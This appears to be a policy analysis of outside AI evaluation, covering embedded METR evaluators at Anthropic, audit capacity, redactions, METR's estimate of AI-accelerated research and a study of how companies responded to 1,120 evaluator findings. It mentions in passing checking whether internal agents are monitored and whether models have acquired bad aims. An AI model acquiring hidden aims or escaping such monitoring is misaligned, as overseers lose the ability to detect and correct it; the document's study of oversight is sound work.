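When Anthropic reworded its automated research threshold in July 2026, outsiders could do little more than compare the date of the change with the date of the next risk report. An evaluator inside the company could find out who proposed the new wording and which test results that person had already seen. The evaluator could also apply both wordings to the newest model before the change took effect and publish the two results together. These steps would give the best evidence yet on whether a company revised a threshold because it had learned something new or because a result was inconvenient. The evaluator would need access to the people who write the policy as well as those who run the tests.

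Charnock and colleagues emphasise that a company's internal systems change quickly as staff fine-tune models, give them new tools and permissions, and connect them to other systems. A developer could build a copy for remote evaluators, but the evaluators would have trouble verifying its accuracy, and it would soon be out of date. An evaluator on site can also check whether a repair still works months later. If an incident occurs, the contracts are already in place and the evaluators know the systems.

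Frequent checks catch faults that an occasional visitor would miss. Some of Anthropic's biological weapons filters were off for eleven months. If an evaluator had a 30% chance of noticing a fault like this on each check, a single visit would miss it 70% of the time, but eleven independent monthly checks would all miss it about 2% of the time (0.7¹¹). In practice the same person may overlook the same thing every month, which is a reason to vary both the checks and the people.

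Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators start by examining how the company monitors its internal agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether the models have acquired bad aims. Evaluators would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company would make a senior employee accountable for responding, and evaluators would take serious unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body. Charnock and colleagues accept periodic visits only as a stopgap where continuous work isn't yet possible.

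### Too few, too close, and chosen by the company

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place in large banks. Krell replied that banks get whole teams, who rotate and follow procedures developed over decades, while METR's staff will spend most of their time keeping up with documents. Krell still prefers six people to none, and wants Anthropic to admit more as its models improve.

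A rough calculation supports Krell. Six people reading full time, at 200 records a day each for 250 days, would read 300,000 in a year. Anthropic went through 481 million in its own search for incidents. A random sample of 300,000 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one example of a problem that occurs once in 100,000 records. But its chance of including one particular record, such as the January break-in that Anthropic's first search missed, would be about 1 in 1,600. Human readers can therefore measure common misbehaviour, but finding the rarest and worst cases depends on software. METR's experience at OpenAI suggests that AI agents are not yet reliable enough to do this unsupervised.

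METR has the money to grow. In August it said it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Qualified people are harder to find, and anyone it places at Anthropic is unavailable for other evaluations.

Social capture is harder to measure. Evaluators who share an office with the people they assess come to like them and understand their difficulties, and may start to give the company the benefit of the doubt without noticing. Rotating evaluators between companies would help. So would a cooling-off period, like the one-year ban that stops some senior American bank examiners from taking paid work from a bank they supervised. METR's critical October review is some evidence that familiarity has not yet made it lenient, but the embedded team had barely started by then.

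Critics also accuse evaluators of being too close to one another. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some have been attacked for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long taken an interest in AI risk. These ties could make evaluators overstate a danger, whereas social capture would make them understate it. Placing evaluators with different backgrounds in the same company would guard against both.

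Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose who evaluates them. They can defend this on practical grounds, because few organisations are qualified and a company has to trust anyone it gives a laptop and a pass. The state panel in California suggested considering whether officials should assign evaluators instead. Under a voluntary arrangement, an evaluator's main protection is being able to leave and say why, so the contract must not prevent that. Charnock and colleagues suggest that exit clauses could let a developer withdraw from an evaluation before the findings are published. That might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would restore the veto that Anthropic has just surrendered to METR.

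Companies that let evaluators in take on security and legal risks. METR disclosed two security incidents in August, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. Evaluators can reduce this risk by working on the company's laptops in its building. The legal risk is harder to reduce. After a data breach at the American bank Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a report by its security consultant, and a court could do the same with an evaluator's notes. As long as embedding is voluntary, a company that invites evaluators in therefore creates evidence that could be used against it, which a more secretive rival avoids. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will mostly have to bear this risk, because an assessment can reassure people only if it could also have embarrassed the developer.

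### METR's measurement of research speed at Anthropic

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states its main point in its title. METR's report of 5 November on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research shows how widely access and evidence can differ. METR did this work separately from the embedding, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the work began well before it.

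From mid-August to late October, METR studied Anthropic data that outsiders rarely see. According to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's commentary, METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, historical figures on how efficiently Anthropic trains its models, computing budgets, staff numbers, how much code teams produced and spending on AI agents. It also read internal surveys and documents about research that models had done on their own. METR interviewed about 15 key staff, though the most sensitive topics were out of scope. Anthropic withheld a few items entirely.

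METR's estimate that progress had become 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The true figure for the index could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.8 times. After weighing its other evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

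Nobody could have made this estimate from public models alone. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic had trained three unreleased models between July and October. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier estimate, which excluded the newest internal models, was about 1.7. Someone who saw only the public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

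The cause of the acceleration is less certain than its speed. METR thought Anthropic's use of AI probably accounted for most of the current acceleration, but that other causes had played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that a faster increase in training compute was not the explanation. Staff who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive with it on average, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These figures came from interviews and informal polls, which METR found hard to interpret.

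A twelvefold gain for individuals could be consistent with a twofold gain for the company. Suppose AI makes 55% of research work 12 times as fast and doesn't speed up the other 45%, such as waiting for experiments to run. The work as a whole then takes 0.45 + 0.55/12 of the original time, or about half. These percentages are illustrative, and staff may also overestimate how much AI helps them. If the figures are right, further gains depend mostly on speeding up the remaining 45%.

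METR gave reasons to doubt its own result. The index covers well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. If Anthropic's older scores understate its earlier progress, the recent acceleration looks larger than it was. METR found no bottleneck likely to stop further progress in the next 12 months. However, it changed its mind about individual bottlenecks several times as more data arrived, and its team did not agree on everything.

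Readers cannot settle these doubts, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything in METR's roughly 100 pages, and its cuts included the analysis of the bottlenecks. In a statement that ETV Bharat reprints, McCandlish defended the redactions partly on the grounds of commercial sensitivity.

The October agreement with the embedded team does not allow redaction for commercial sensitivity. If METR repeated the study under those terms, Anthropic would have to argue that figures on training efficiency or staff productivity are details of model architecture in order to redact them, and METR could dispute that in public. This would be a good test of how narrow the redaction categories are.

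### Who decides whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

Cotra's reading that Anthropic had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold went further than METR's formal review. The measurement cannot settle the question, because the estimate is just below the doubling that the policy requires and the interval extends well to either side of that doubling. The outcome therefore depends on the standard of proof. If Anthropic reasoned as it did about Claude Opus 4, it would treat the threshold as crossed because it could not rule that out, but if it waited for proof of a doubling, it could reasonably say that the evidence fell short.

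Anthropic's own leaders make this decision, and the timing was awkward because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. McCandlish wrote on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. About two weeks later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy.

METR had no power over Anthropic's decision, but it changed what Anthropic had to explain. Before November, outsiders relied mostly on the company's own account of how fast its research was going. METR found that the public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Now anyone can compare Anthropic's decision with an outside estimate and its margin of error. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the unredacted report, which would let someone outside the company check the rest.

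### What became of 1,120 findings

METR's report drew a public reply within a day, which is unusual. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026, looked for public evidence that companies or policymakers had acted on outside evaluators' findings. It covered 449 reports on advanced AI models, published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026.

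| Findings | Number | How the authors selected them |
|---|---|---|
| All distinct findings | 1,120 | Every separate result about an advanced model |
| Adverse findings | 211 | Empirical results about a named model or developer that may be a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks |
| Significant findings | 179 | Adverse findings that met risk criteria set in advance |
| Significant findings without a documented response | 154 | The company had published no specific and proportionate action that it attributed to the finding |

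A response counted if the company publicly described a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly credited the finding. By that definition, companies responded to 25 of the 179 significant findings, or 14%. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings and took binding action in only one case.

Companies may have acted on some of the 86% of serious warnings that drew no public response. A developer may fix a problem without announcing it, especially when attackers could learn from an announcement where to look. It may also have found the same flaw itself and see no reason to credit anyone else. Developers also sometimes fix what government testers find before anything is public. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154, the share without any response would fall from 86% to 43%. Companies also had at most about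 three months to respond to findings from August 2026 before the study appeared.

Public records can also make companies look better than they are. A company can announce a new filter in response to a finding without showing that the filter works, and few evaluators get the access to go back and check. Outsiders can't tell an undocumented repair from a neglected problem, so even a company that repairs everything has a reason to document its repairs.

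Another problem is that the definition of an adverse finding refers to safety frameworks that keep changing. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025, for example, so an alarming result about a model's persuasiveness might count as a hazard under one version of its framework but not the next. Anyone who repeats the study should record which version of each framework applied when a finding appeared, and how many findings stopped counting because a company revised its framework.

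The Belfer Center also compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concluded that formal arrangements like those in other industries, covering access, response, repair, verification and follow-up, could make companies respond more consistently. Stephen Casper worked on both this study and Charnock and colleagues' paper, so the two recommendations are not fully independent.

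Air safety has one of the clearest of these arrangements. Like METR, the National Transportation Safety Board cannot force anyone to adopt its recommendations. But when the board sends a recommendation to the Department of Transportation, the department must by law say within 90 days whether it will carry out the recommendation and, if not, why. The board then publishes its opinion on whether the response is acceptable. A recommendation can stay open for years, and its status is public.

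AI companies and evaluators could copy most of this without a law. Charnock and colleagues already want the developer to publish which recommendations it will adopt, with a plan and regular progress reports. The evaluator, not the company, should repeat the test and then decide whether the finding is closed. Each register entry should also state how the finding was closed. A company can deal with a model that exceeds a threshold by adding safeguards, showing that the test was faulty or raising the threshold, and recording all three as "resolved" would hide which one the company did.
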